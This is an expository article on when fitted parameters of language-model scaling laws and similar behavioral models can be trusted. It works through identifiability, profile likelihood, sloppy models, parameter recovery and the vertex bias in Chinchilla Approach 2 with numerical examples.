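# When the fitted parameters of behavioral models of language models can be trusted

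## What is a behavioral model of a language model, and what could its parameters mean?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text comes next. Engineers train it with an algorithm that adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a large body of text well. Nobody specifies the resulting behavior in advance, so researchers have to study it afterwards. Some trace how the weights produce an answer. Others record the program's outputs or test scores, without examining the weights, and look for a short formula that reproduces them. Such a formula is a behavioral, or phenomenological, model of the language model.

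The parameters of a behavioral model are constants whose values are estimated from data. There are usually three to five of them, occasionally a few hundred. A language model's weights are also called parameters, so a seven-billion-parameter language model has seven billion weights. Many behavioral model parameters have names such as "ability", "prior" or "irreducible loss", which can lead readers to treat the estimated values as facts about the language model, as a boiling point is a fact about a liquid. Sometimes that is reasonable, but often the value supports only a much weaker claim.

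### How a fit works

The best-known behavioral model describes loss, the average penalty that a language model incurs for giving too little probability to the text that actually came next. Loss falls as developers train larger models on more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind proposed a formula for that fall, which the field calls the Chinchilla scaling law. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, write it as

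L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the predicted loss, N is the number of weights in the language model, and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in its training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the training text became. The term A/N^α is the extra loss due to limited model size. A sets its scale, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows. B and β do the same for limited data.

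*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) sets out the steps that turn training runs into values for these five constants. The researcher first collects the data, with each run contributing one point that consists of a size, an amount of text and a measured loss. Other researchers later recovered 245 such points from the original Chinchilla publication. The researcher then chooses a functional form, which is the formula before its parameters have values, and a measure of error, which is a single number for how far the formula's predictions lie from the data. The simplest measure is the sum of the squared gaps. The Chinchilla researchers instead used a Huber loss on logarithms, which squares small gaps but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few botched runs cannot dominate the result.

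An optimizer then searches for the five parameter values with the smallest error. It starts from a guess, adjusts all five values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats until no small change helps. Because the search can stop before finding the best values, the Chinchilla procedure runs it from a grid of 4,500 starting guesses and keeps the best result. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the recovered data after dropping five outliers and got E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367.

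With that α, doubling N multiplies the size term by 2^−0.347, or about 0.79. Increasing N from one billion weights to ten billion reduces the term from about 0.36 to 0.16.

Every step of fitting a model involves a choice, and these choices vary considerably between papers. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, lists fits made with different optimizers, error measures and starting values, and notes that many papers don't state which optimizer or error measure they used.

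### Two other formulas that recur

Language models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a prompt that pairs a few English words with their French translations and ends on "cheese" and a blank, which the model should fill with *fromage*. Success generally rises with the number of examples, and a formula with three constants can describe the rise. The constants set the level that success approaches, the size of the rise and its speed.

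Ability-and-difficulty models describe test results. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give each language model one capability number and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and it rises with capability at a rate set by the slope. They use least squares to fit roughly 250 constants to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which takes a few seconds.

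### Four readings of one exponent

Suppose a fit returns α = 0.347. A reader might interpret this value in at least four ways, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before.

The most modest reading is that α summarizes the existing data. Across those 240 runs, given this formula and the fitted values of the other constants, the size-dependent part of the loss shrank by about 21% with each doubling of N. This reading implies nothing about further runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, stays close to it by calling the scaling law a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

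A more ambitious reader takes α as a constant that predicts new data. A laboratory relies on this when it fits the law to small models and uses it to plan a large one. The natural check is to keep some data out of the fit. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes such a check for a method of training across loosely connected machines. The researchers fitted several formulas without the losses from the largest model size, 2.4 billion weights, then compared each formula's errors in predicting those losses. A simple power law and a Chinchilla-style sum of terms both did significantly worse than the alternatives. The test was easier than a real forecast, though, because the researchers also used the held-out losses to choose among 256 candidate fits of each formula.

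On a stronger reading again, α is a stable property of the language model, one that would come out the same under changes that ought not to matter. For this particular parameter the claim has an odd feature. A single trained model has one size and one loss, and no slope at all. If α belongs to anything, it belongs to a family of models, or to the recipe and text that produced them. (An ability score, by contrast, does attach to one model.)

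Researchers disagree about which of these it is, and much of the evidence concerns data exponents, the counterparts of β. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent from two statistics of the training text: how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the preceding context lengthens. The formula gives 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and 0.141 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Models of two designs, trained from scratch, followed curves compatible with these predictions, which suggests that the exponent is a property of the text. However, the researchers had to estimate the predictability statistic from the losses of trained models, although several quite different architectures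 gave consistent estimates.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue nearly the reverse. In their account, the exponents for size and data are both near one third whatever the text, for generic reasons. The data exponent, for instance, follows from softmax, the step that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities. Only the coefficients, such as A and B, depend on the text and the architecture. Their standard of agreement is fairly loose, since they count both 0.28 and 0.37, two published estimates of β from the Chinchilla data, as close to one third. They also suggest a way to reconcile the two views, in which the text determines the exponent early in training and the one-third law applies later, so the exponent would change during a single training run.

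The training recipe may also matter. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured a size exponent of about 0.31 with one training algorithm and 0.12 with another, under the same data conditions. They used random-feature regression, a simplified stand-in for a neural network, and leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports that the algorithm changes the course of training but leaves the best attainable data exponent at one third. In two-layer language models, Barkeshli and colleagues found a mean α of about 0.35 under the standard rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates, and about 0.5 under a different rule. Context length and batch size also differed between the two sets of runs, so the rule may not account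 for the whole difference. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, reports that fitted exponents appear to depend more on the data than on architectural details, and that current theory only partly explains this.

On the strongest reading, the parameter corresponds to some part of the model's processing, so a researcher could in principle find α by looking inside the model. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) describe a mechanism that might fit this reading in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. A language model stores a vector for each of fifty thousand or more tokens in a space with at most a few thousand dimensions (the model's width). That is too many vectors for all of them to be perpendicular, so they overlap, and geometry implies that their average squared overlap shrinks in proportion to 1/width. If overlap causes confusion between tokens, and that confusion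 causes loss, then this part of the loss should also fall in proportion to 1/width, giving an exponent of 1 for width.

Liu and colleagues varied the crowding in a toy network and found that heavy crowding produced an exponent near 1 across a wide range of data. In four families of openly available language models, the overlaps in the output layer shrank roughly as 1/width, and the loss fell with width with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Among the Chinchilla models, N grew roughly as width to the power 2.52, so an α of 0.35 corresponds to a width exponent of 0.88.

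This goes well beyond curve-fitting because it ties the exponent to something measurable inside the model. But it does not show that the overlaps cause the scaling in real language models, because the researchers varied the crowding only in the toy network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, similarly objects that the measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but do not identify what drives the loss through the rest of the network. The review proposes testing whether the overlaps predict how loss changes when width or the statistics of the features change.

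### What a close fit can hide

All of these interpretations start from the same curve, fitted closely to the same points. Two common faults can make the parameters unreliable even when the fit is close.

Overfitting happens when a formula is flexible enough to fit the noise in a data set as well as the trend. Suppose a language model answers 40%, 54%, 58%, 65% and 66% of questions correctly when the prompt contains one, two, three, four and five examples. A fourth-degree polynomial has five constants and passes through all five points exactly, but it predicts 30% at six examples and −96% at seven. The curve 70 − 30/n, where n is the number of examples, has two constants and misses some of the points by as much as 2.5 percentage points. It predicts 65% at six examples and 66% at seven. The polynomial fits the five points better, but its predictions are useless because its constants partly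 reflect noise.

A behavioral model is misspecified when its functional form is wrong, so that no parameter values make it true. More data generally helps with overfitting, but it can only expose misspecification, not fix it. For example, some researchers fit loss against size without the floor E, which assumes that a large enough model would predict text perfectly. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a series of openly released language models, with and without a floor. The exponent changed by nearly a factor of two, and the squared error by almost a factor of ten. The fit without a floor still produces a definite exponent, and the optimizer gives no warning because it only finds the best values for the form it is given.

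A misspecified formula can still be a useful summary. *Statistical laws in linguistics* (Altmann and Gerlach, 2015) describes this for regularities such as Zipf's law, which relates how often a word occurs to its rank in a frequency list. As text databases grow, strict statistical tests reject such laws, but the laws still describe the general pattern much better than their rivals do. Problems arise when someone treats a constant from the false formula as a property of language.

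A close fit by itself supports only the summary reading. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted four formulas to in-context learning curves from small models trained on artificial data. With all the data available, the four had nearly identical errors, between 0.027 and 0.028 on a normalized scale. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the errors ran from 0.049 to 0.114, and the formula with the worst predictions had been one of the better fits to the full data.

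Even with a single formula, fits that are almost equally good can give very different predictions. On a synthetic data set, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two sets of parameter values for the same scaling law, both with errors within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the training range, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differ by a factor of 74.6.

Psychologists have had the same argument about their own theories. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, point out that a good fit doesn't show what results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, or whether any other result was likely. If a theory could have fitted every plausible outcome, fitting the one that occurred is no evidence for it.

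The same worry applies to the parameters of a behavioral model, where it raises three practical questions. Do the data determine the parameter's value, or would very different values have fitted about as well (what statisticians call the problem of identifiability)? Does the fitted formula predict data that weren't used to fit it? And does a parameter with a name like "ability" or "prior" behave as that name implies when someone changes the test, the prompt or the model?

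## Do the data determine the parameter?

Identifiability, the question of whether the data rule out very different values of a parameter, has two parts.

A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited noise-free data would leave only one possible value for it. This depends on the formula and on what researchers can measure, so they can often check it with algebra before collecting any data. A parameter is practically identifiable if the available data confine it to a usefully narrow range. This also depends on how many measurements there are, how widely they are spread and how noisy they are.

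Much of the work on checking these properties comes from systems biology, where researchers often fit long formulas to a few noisy measurements. Researchers who model behavior have used this work less. In *Investigating parameter identifiability and "sloppiness" in a dynamical model of reading*, Smith, Vasishth and Engbert (2024) say that identifiability has received little attention in cognitive science, although many models in that field are open to the same problems.

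### When more data cannot help

The formula y = abx is the simplest example of a structural failure. Suppose a = 2 and b = 3, so that y = 6x. The settings a = 1, b = 6 and a = 600, b = 0.01 give the same line. More or cleaner data can determine the slope more precisely, but can't determine a and b separately, because they affect y only through their product.

Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, picture the fitting error as the height of a landscape over all parameter settings. If the data depend on two parameters, *a* and *b*, only through their product, the lowest points form an endless, perfectly flat valley. Less noise makes the valley's walls steeper but leaves its floor flat, so determining the parameters requires a new kind of measurement, such as one of *a* alone.

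In longer formulas the redundancy is harder to see. Raue and colleagues fitted a model with seven constants to data on a signaling pathway in cells, and four of the seven turned out to have no determinable value. The laboratory had measured the proteins in arbitrary units. If someone multiplies the starting concentration by ten and divides both unit-conversion factors and one reaction rate by ten, every predicted measurement stays the same. (Ability scores for language models have a similar freedom in their zero point and unit.)

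Even when the formula is sound, the chosen measurements may not determine all its parameters. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (Wang and Hao, 2025) uses the polynomial θ₁ + θ₂t² + θ₃[(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) + 2] as a test case. The bracket equals 2 at t = 1, 2 and 3, so measurements at those points determine θ₂ and the sum θ₁ + 2θ₃, but not θ₁ or θ₃ individually. Adding a measurement at t = 4, where the bracket equals 8, would determine both.

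Scaling-law studies can have the same problem. Many laboratories train all their models at one fixed ratio k of training tokens D to weights N, so D = kN. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that if the two exponents in the Chinchilla formula are equal, the size term A/N^α and the data term B/D^α then merge into a single term ψ/N^α, with ψ = A + B/k^α. The runs determine ψ but not A and B separately. For example, with both exponents at 0.35 and k = 20, A = 400 with B = 1,000 and A = 575 with B = 500 both give a ψ of about 750.

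Real exponents are close but not equal; the Chinchilla researchers reported about 0.34 and 0.28. A and B are then structurally identifiable, since perfect data would separate them. But as the gap between the exponents shrinks, the confidence interval for A widens relative to the one for ψ, at least as fast as one over the gap, so A and B are practically unidentifiable when the exponents are close enough.

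### When the data at hand are too few or too noisy

Comparing two settings of the constants E, A and α in a smaller formula, L = E + A·x^(−α), shows how a practical failure arises. Here x is the scale of a training run relative to the smallest run.

| Setting | x = 1 | x = 3.16 | x = 10 | x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 1.7, A = 2.0, α = 0.300 | 3.700 | 3.116 | 2.702 | 1.952 |
| E = 1.5, A = 2.2, α = 0.262 | 3.700 | 3.127 | 2.703 | 1.860 |

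The predicted losses are nearly equal at x = 1 and x = 10. They differ by about 0.01 at x = 3.16 and by about 0.09 at x = 1,000. Suppose a laboratory has three runs, at x = 1, 3.16 and 10, and that repeating a run typically changes its loss by 0.01. The largest difference between the two curves at those three points is about the size of the noise, so nobody could tell from the runs whether the setting with floor E = 1.5 or the one with E = 1.7 was right.

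The lower floor goes unnoticed because a larger A and a slower decay offset it. *Skaling* (2026), a paper on scaling-law formulas, reports the same behavior in real fits, where E is hard to estimate because the other coefficients easily shift to offset it.

Algebra shows how much the noise matters. Call the three losses y₁, y₂ and y₃. Because the sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the three values y − E form a geometric sequence, which gives

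E = (y₁y₃ − y₂²) / (y₁ + y₃ − 2y₂)

So three exact losses determine E, and the parameter is structurally identifiable. But the denominator, which measures how far the three losses depart from a straight line, is only 0.17. Raising the middle loss by 0.01 changes the computed E from 1.70 to 1.51, and lowering it by 0.01 gives 1.85.

This also undermines a common visual check, in which researchers subtract E from the losses and look for a straight line on logarithmic axes. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that the check requires a very accurate E, which researchers often don't have until they have found the best fit.

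### Profile likelihood

Profile likelihood is the standard way to find out how far a parameter can move before the fit suffers. The likelihood of a parameter setting is the probability (or probability density) that it assigns to the observed data, and researchers usually work with its logarithm. If the noise is independent from run to run and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant, minus half the sum of the squared residuals, each first divided by σ. (A residual is the gap between a measured loss and the predicted one.)

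Suppose the three measured losses fall exactly on the first curve in the table, with σ = 0.01. The best fit is then E = 1.7, A = 2.0 and α = 0.300. To profile E, the researcher fixes it at another value, say 1.5, and refits the other two constants, which gives A = 2.20 and α = 0.264. This is the best-fitting curve with a floor of 1.5, and its log-likelihood is 0.35 below the maximum. The researcher then repeats this for a range of values of E.

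| Fixed E | Refitted A | Refitted α | Drop in log-likelihood | Predicted loss at x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 0.212 | 2.04 | 1.70 |
| 1.3 | 2.40 | 0.235 | 1.11 | 1.77 |
| 1.5 | 2.20 | 0.264 | 0.35 | 1.86 |
| 1.7 | 2.00 | 0.300 | 0 | 1.95 |
| 1.9 | 1.80 | 0.348 | 0.60 | 2.06 |
| 2.1 | 1.61 | 0.415 | 3.33 | 2.19 |

The 95% interval contains every value of E whose drop is at most 1.92, so here it runs from about E = 1.12 to E = 2.02. The cut-off comes from a standard approximation in which twice the drop, when E is fixed at its true value, follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A variable with that distribution is below 3.84 in 95% of cases, and half of 3.84 is 1.92. For a joint region covering two parameters, the cut-off is about 3.00 (*Parameter identifiability, parameter estimation and model prediction for differential equation models*, 2024).

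Refitting A and α is essential because E would look extremely well determined without it. If the researcher moved E to 1.5 but left A and α alone, every predicted loss would fall by 0.2, or twenty times the noise, and the log-likelihood would drop by 600. An interval calculated that way would run from 1.69 to 1.71.

A near-optimal set contains all parameter settings whose fitting error is within a stated tolerance of the best possible, such as the 1% that Mlodozeniec and Frei used. Unlike the likelihood cut-off, a fixed percentage does not account for the noise or the number of runs. With squared errors and a noise level estimated from the fit, a 1% rise in error lowers the log-likelihood by about 1.2 for 240 runs, but by only about 0.15 for 30 runs.

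### Sharp, one-sided and flat profiles

*Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (2012) describes three typical profile shapes, and small changes to the three-run example produce all of them.

A sharp profile drops quickly on both sides of the best value. Suppose the laboratory adds a fourth run at x = 1,000, with the same noise, and its loss also lies on the first curve. The interval for E then shrinks from 1.12–2.02 to about 1.65–1.75.

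A one-sided profile crosses the cut-off in one direction only. This happens in the three-run example when the noise is 0.04 instead of 0.01. Above the best value of E, the drop still reaches 1.92, at about E = 2.5. Below it, the drop levels off at 1.52 and never reaches the cut-off. As E falls, A grows and α shrinks, and the curve approaches a formula in which every tenfold increase in scale reduces the loss by the same amount. With this much noise, three runs cannot exclude such a formula. Since loss cannot be negative, we can conclude only that E lies between 0 and about 2.5. The runs don't establish whether the loss has a floor above zero.

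A flat profile means that the fit is equally good whatever the parameter's value. Suppose the laboratory has runs only at x = 1 and x = 10. For any E below 2.70, it can set A to 3.70 − E and then choose an α that makes the curve pass exactly through both losses. E = 0 works with α = 0.136, and E = 2.6 works with an α of about 1.03. A run at a third size would help determine E, but repeating the same two runs would not, however many times it was done.

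Raue and colleagues call a parameter identifiable when its interval is finite. E is identifiable by this definition in the original example, with an interval from 1.12 to 2.02. However, as E varies across that interval, the loss predicted at x = 1,000 runs from about 1.71 to 2.14, which could easily be too wide a range for a laboratory deciding whether to pay for the large run. A finite interval is a minimum requirement, and how narrow it needs to be depends on how the estimate will be used.

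### The curvature shortcut

Profiling requires refitting the formula many times for every parameter. A faster method uses only the curvature of the log-likelihood at the best fit. The researcher calculates how much the prediction for each measurement changes per unit change in each parameter, then combines these sensitivities with the noise level to form the Fisher information matrix. The inverse of this matrix gives an approximate standard deviation for each parameter. In effect, this method replaces the true profile with a parabola that matches it at the peak.

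The shortcut is exact for formulas that are linear in their parameters. For E in the three-run example, however, it gives 1.29 to 2.11, while the profile gives 1.12 to 2.02. The shortcut's parabola is symmetric and the true profile is not, so the shortcut wrongly excludes values such as 1.2 and includes values such as 2.1. Its interval also depends on an arbitrary choice of whether to fit E or its logarithm. With the logarithm, which the Chinchilla procedure uses, the shortcut gives 1.33 to 2.17. The profile interval is the same either way.

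With noise of 0.04, the shortcut fails, giving an interval for the floor from 0.04 to 3.36. The lower limit is an artifact, because the true profile never reaches the cut-off on that side. The upper limit is implausibly high, because the data already include a loss of 2.70.

In *On structural and practical identifiability*, Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) found the same faults in published biological models. The shortcut's interval was too wide for one parameter, too narrow for another, and finite for a third whose true interval was unbounded. Raue and colleagues had explained that the last error is unavoidable because a parabola keeps falling and so cannot represent a profile that levels off.

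Not everyone accepts that this disqualifies the method. Wang and Hao (2025) call all parameters practically identifiable exactly when the Fisher information matrix has an inverse, which makes the check fast even for large models. By that standard, E is identifiable from the three runs at any noise level, because changing the noise level only multiplies the matrix by a constant. But this standard is for a narrower question, whether small changes in the data would produce only limited changes in the estimate.

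The same researchers have since found another weakness in the Fisher matrix, which leaves out a part of the curvature that depends on the residuals and on how the sensitivities change. Wang and Hao (2026), in *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*, report that in a model of HIV infection this omission put the estimate of a parameter's uncertainty off by more than a factor of ten. Restoring the missing term improves the estimate at the peak and takes little extra computation. The improved estimate still doesn't describe the profile further out, so for a formula with three to five constants there is little reason not to compute the profile itself.

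### Sloppy models

The Fisher matrix also shows which combinations of parameters the data determine. In the three-run example, its eigenvalues are roughly 11, 1.6 and 0.001, in units set by the noise. Each corresponds to a direction in which the three constants change together, and the larger the eigenvalue, the better the data determine that direction. In the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, E rises by 0.2 while A falls by 0.2 and α rises by about 0.04, which is almost exactly the step from the second curve to the first.

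Researchers call a model sloppy when these eigenvalues differ by several orders of magnitude (Dufresne, Harrington and Raman, 2018, *The Geometry of Sloppiness*). They call the well-determined combinations of parameters "stiff" and the poorly determined ones "sloppy". Sloppiness differs from non-identifiability because a sloppy combination may still have a finite interval if the data are precise enough, and because the eigenvalues depend on the units of the parameters.

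A model can predict well even if it is sloppy, meaning that most combinations of its parameters could change enormously with little effect on the predictions. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021) review examples from physics and biology in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*. Their explanation is that only a few "stiff" combinations affect the predictions, and the data determine exactly those. The range of behavior that such a model can produce resembles a ribbon, long in a few directions and extremely thin in the rest. Changing a sloppy combination only moves the model across a thin direction.

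The three-run example behaves this way within the range of its data. At x = 5, where there is no run, the six curves in the profile table predict losses between 2.92 and 2.94, although their floors range from 1.1 to 2.1, so a laboratory could interpolate with any of them. At x = 1,000 the predictions range from 1.70 to 2.19, because the combination that barely affects the loss between x = 1 and x = 10 affects it strongly there. Whether a combination is sloppy therefore depends on which predictions someone wants. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a paper on forecasting with S-shaped growth curves, adds that sloppy models are usable for forecasts only if there is enough data to fix the stiff combinations.

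A researcher who cares about a forecast rather than a parameter's value can profile the forecast directly. In the procedure Wieland and colleagues describe, the researcher fixes the predicted value, refits all the parameters under that constraint, and repeats this for other predicted values. The result is a range that reflects the uncertainty in the prediction, even if no single parameter is well determined.

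### What to do about a loose parameter

The easiest remedy is to report what the data do determine. For y = abx, that is the product ab. In the profile table, E and A add up to almost exactly 3.7 in every row, so the three runs determine their sum, which is the loss of the smallest run. Tracking how the refitted constants change along a profile often reveals such a combination. *Determining Structurally Identifiable Parameter Combinations Using Subset Profiling* (2013) warns that this can fail if, with one parameter held fixed, the others can still compensate for one another and hide the relationship.

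New data help most where the curves that still fit the existing data differ most. Raue and colleagues therefore recommend taking the measurement whose predicted value varies most along the profile. In the example, that measurement is at the largest feasible x. One run at x = 1,000 narrows the interval for E about as much as repeating all three original runs 80 times.

For the scaling laws that Kricheli and colleagues studied, the runs need to cover a wider range of token-to-weight ratios. The two settings that gave the same ψ at a ratio of 20 give values of about 600 and 675 at a ratio of 100. For a model with a billion weights, that is a difference of about 0.05 in loss, which a laboratory could hope to measure. Kricheli and colleagues tested this by training about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million weights. In 97.3% of comparisons, fits to runs that varied model size and amount of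 text more independently predicted held-out losses better than fits to runs at fixed ratios. They did not test large models, and they used a single training recipe.

Independent information can also constrain a parameter that the data leave uncertain. If other experiments had established that α is 0.300, the three runs would confine E to between about 1.66 and 1.74. But any error in the borrowed value carries over to the estimate of E. With α fixed at 0.262 instead, the same runs give E = 1.49 and an interval of about 1.44 to 1.54, which is just as narrow but excludes the true value. Wieland and colleagues make a similar point about Bayesian fits, in which a researcher specifies in advance, as a prior, which parameter values are plausible. An informative prior makes a non-identifiable parameter look determined, so they would use one only where real knowledge supports it.

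Choosing a formula with fewer constants can limit what the fit explains. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, Browning and Simpson (2022) fitted several growth models to simulated measurements of a tumor's radius. The simplest had two constants and the most elaborate had eight, yet their fitted curves looked the same. The simple model's two constants were identifiable, but they describe only how fast the tumor grows and how large it gets. Questions about oxygen and nutrients required the larger models, whose constants could not be determined from the radius alone. Similarly, the parameters of a behavioral model of a language model may be well determined and still reveal little about the process that produced the behavior.

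### A prefactor that changes the answer a hundredfold

A recent fit to real language models shows how an assumption can hide an identifiability problem. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) treats language as the output of a randomly generated grammar. The grammar's rules turn hidden symbols, comparable to "noun phrase", into other hidden symbols and eventually into words. Here N is the number of hidden symbols, not the number of weights as it is in the scaling laws.

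In this theory, a longer text uses more of the rules, and each rule that appears for the first time reveals something about which grammar produced the text. The next token therefore becomes slowly more predictable as the preceding text gets longer. At leading order, the remaining uncertainty about the next token exceeds its long-run floor by an amount proportional to

c · N^(1−a) · K^(a−1)

where K is the length of the preceding text, a sets the speed of the decline, and c is the information that each newly used rule reveals, in bits.

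De Giuli fitted the full version of this formula to published curves for four language models on a collection of web text, and for one of them also on poetry and on Wikipedia. With c set to one bit, the six fits gave values of N between 53 and 139, and most of the fits followed the data closely over a wide range of lengths. When De Giuli multiplied c by 0.05, the fits were equally good and the value of a hardly changed, but N rose to around 10,000.

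The formula shows why. The data determine the product c · N^(1−a), much as they determined ab in y = abx. If c is divided by 20, N must grow by a factor of 20^(1/(1−a)) to keep the product the same. For OLMo 2 on web text, where a is 0.363, that factor is about 110, so N goes from 68 to roughly 7,500. The data determine the exponent a much better, because it controls the shape of the curve and not just its height.

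De Giuli's separate analysis of word frequencies in natural languages suggests an N of about 10,000, and De Giuli offers two explanations for the discrepancy. The decline in uncertainty may reflect only part of the complexity of language, with the small N applying to that part. Or language models may capture the full N, with each rule revealing much less than one bit. We cannot tell from the fits which explanation is right, because a suitable c would produce almost any N. De Giuli therefore describes the small values as representative rather than quantitative. An independent measurement of c would show which explanation is right.

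Profile likelihood would not have revealed the problem here. If a researcher fixes c at one bit and profiles N, the other constants cannot compensate for changes in N, so the profile could well be sharp. It would be flat only if c could vary too.

### What the method takes for granted

Profile likelihood compares parameter settings within one formula and one description of the noise, and it assumes both are correct. Raue and colleagues make it a condition that the model describes the data sufficiently well.

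The size of each drop in log-likelihood depends on the noise model. If the noise in the three-run example were 0.02 instead of 0.01, every drop in the profile table would be a quarter as large, and the interval for E would stretch from zero to about 2.23. The calculation also treats each run as independent, so errors that several runs share, for example from a common flaw in the evaluation text, would make the calculation wrong. Quinn and colleagues observe that any fit involves assumptions about noise, whether or not the researcher states them. For example, a rise in the Huber loss used in the Chinchilla procedure can be converted to a drop in log-likelihood only after someone specifies how large the noise is.

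A wrong formula is worse, because it can produce a narrow interval that excludes the true value. Suppose a researcher fits the same three losses with a power law that has no floor, L = A·x^(−α), when the true exponent is 0.300. With noise of 0.01, the best-fitting exponent is 0.138, with a 95% interval of about 0.134 to 0.142. An attentive researcher would notice the mistake, because the fitted curve misses the middle loss by three times the noise. With noise of 0.04, the same miss looks like chance, and the wider interval of about 0.12 to 0.15 is still far below 0.300.

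## What can be learned by fitting data whose true parameters are known?

With real data, researchers can't check a fitted parameter against its true value. So they choose values for all the parameters, generate artificial data from the formula, and check whether their usual fitting procedure recovers those values. Such data are called synthetic ground truth, and the exercise is called parameter recovery. It tests every step from the data to the reported number, including the optimizer and any shortcuts in the method, and it works even for methods that have no likelihood to profile.

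### How a recovery study works

The simulated data should match the real data in sample size, spacing and noise. In the three-run example, the true values are E = 1.7, A = 2.0 and α = 0.300, and the noise is 0.01. The researcher calculates the three exact losses, adds random noise to each, fits the formula and records the estimates, then repeats this thousands of times with new noise.

The estimates of E average about 1.67, so the procedure has a bias of −0.03. Their standard deviation of about 0.23 is a far bigger problem, since a single study could easily report 1.5 or 1.9. The errors in E and A have a correlation of about −0.999 because of the trade-off seen in the profile of E.

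Simulating from one set of true values is not enough, because the precision of an estimate can depend on those values. If the true α were 0.6, the same three runs with the same noise would give a standard deviation for E of only about 0.06. Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma, in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, describe this as a general problem with nonlinear models of human decisions. Some parameter values are easier to recover than others, how well one parameter can be recovered depends on the others, and both patterns change with the design of the experiment. A researcher therefore needs to simulate from several plausible sets of parameter values, preferably before collecting any data.

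Model recovery applies the same idea to the choice between formulas. The researcher simulates data from each rival formula and counts how often the comparison picks the one that generated the data. In the three-run example, the rivals could be a power law with a floor and one without. Suppose the researcher accepts a floor only if it raises the best log-likelihood by more than 1.92. This rule detects a real floor in about 96% of simulated data sets when the noise is 0.01, but in only about 15% when the noise is 0.04. When there is no floor, the rule wrongly adds one about 2.5% of the time. At the higher noise level, a result of "no floor" is therefore weak evidence against a floor, because most data sets of either kind produce it.

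### A parabola fitted to perfect data

Recovery tests have exposed a fault in Approach 2, one of the most popular ways of using the Chinchilla scaling law. The Chinchilla researchers developed it as one way to work out how to divide training compute between model size and the amount of training text. It avoids fitting all five of the law's constants, and laboratories including Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have since adopted it.

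The budget C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is roughly 6ND. At a fixed budget, a larger model trains on less text. Very small models do badly because they have too few weights, and very large ones because they train on too little text, so a plot of loss against the logarithm of N is U-shaped. In Approach 2, the researcher trains models of several sizes at each budget, fits a parabola to their losses, and takes the size at its lowest point (the vertex) as the best. The researcher then plots the best sizes, or the matching token counts, against the budget on logarithmic axes and fits a straight line. The line's slope is the scaling exponent, and extending the line gives an estimate of the best size or token count for a much larger run.

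If the Chinchilla formula is true, the slope for tokens should be α/(α + β). To test whether Approach 2 recovers this slope, Czech and colleagues generated noise-free losses from the formula at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 operations, with 15 model sizes centered on the true optimum at each budget. With α = β = 0.31, the method recovered the slope and the intercept almost exactly.

With the published Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the slope was still right, but the intercept was −0.578 instead of −0.555, an error of 4.1%. The intercept is a logarithm, so the recommended token count is 5.1% too low at every budget.

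The reason is that the U is lopsided. Let w be the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size for that budget. The budget is fixed, so the amount of text falls by the same factor as the size rises. At the best size the slopes of the two loss terms cancel, which allows the formula to be rewritten as

L = E + K·[e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β]

where K depends on the budget but not on w. Near the best size, this is approximately

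L ≈ constant + K(α + β)·[w²/2 − (α − β)·w³/6]

The w² term is a parabola with its vertex at the true optimum. The w³ term makes one side of the loss curve steeper than the other, and it disappears only when α = β. When α is larger than β, loss rises faster for models that are too small than for models that are too large. A parabola is symmetric, so the best-fitting one shifts its vertex toward the gentler side, where models are larger and trained on fewer tokens.

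K multiplies the whole bracket, so it doesn't affect the vertex's position. The shift is therefore the same at every budget, and it changes the final line's intercept but not its slope. For 15 evenly spaced sizes between 1/k and k times the optimum, the w³ term shifts the vertex by about 0.114·(α − β)·(ln k)². With the Chinchilla exponents and k = 16, the shift is 0.052, which accounts for the missing 5.1% of tokens.

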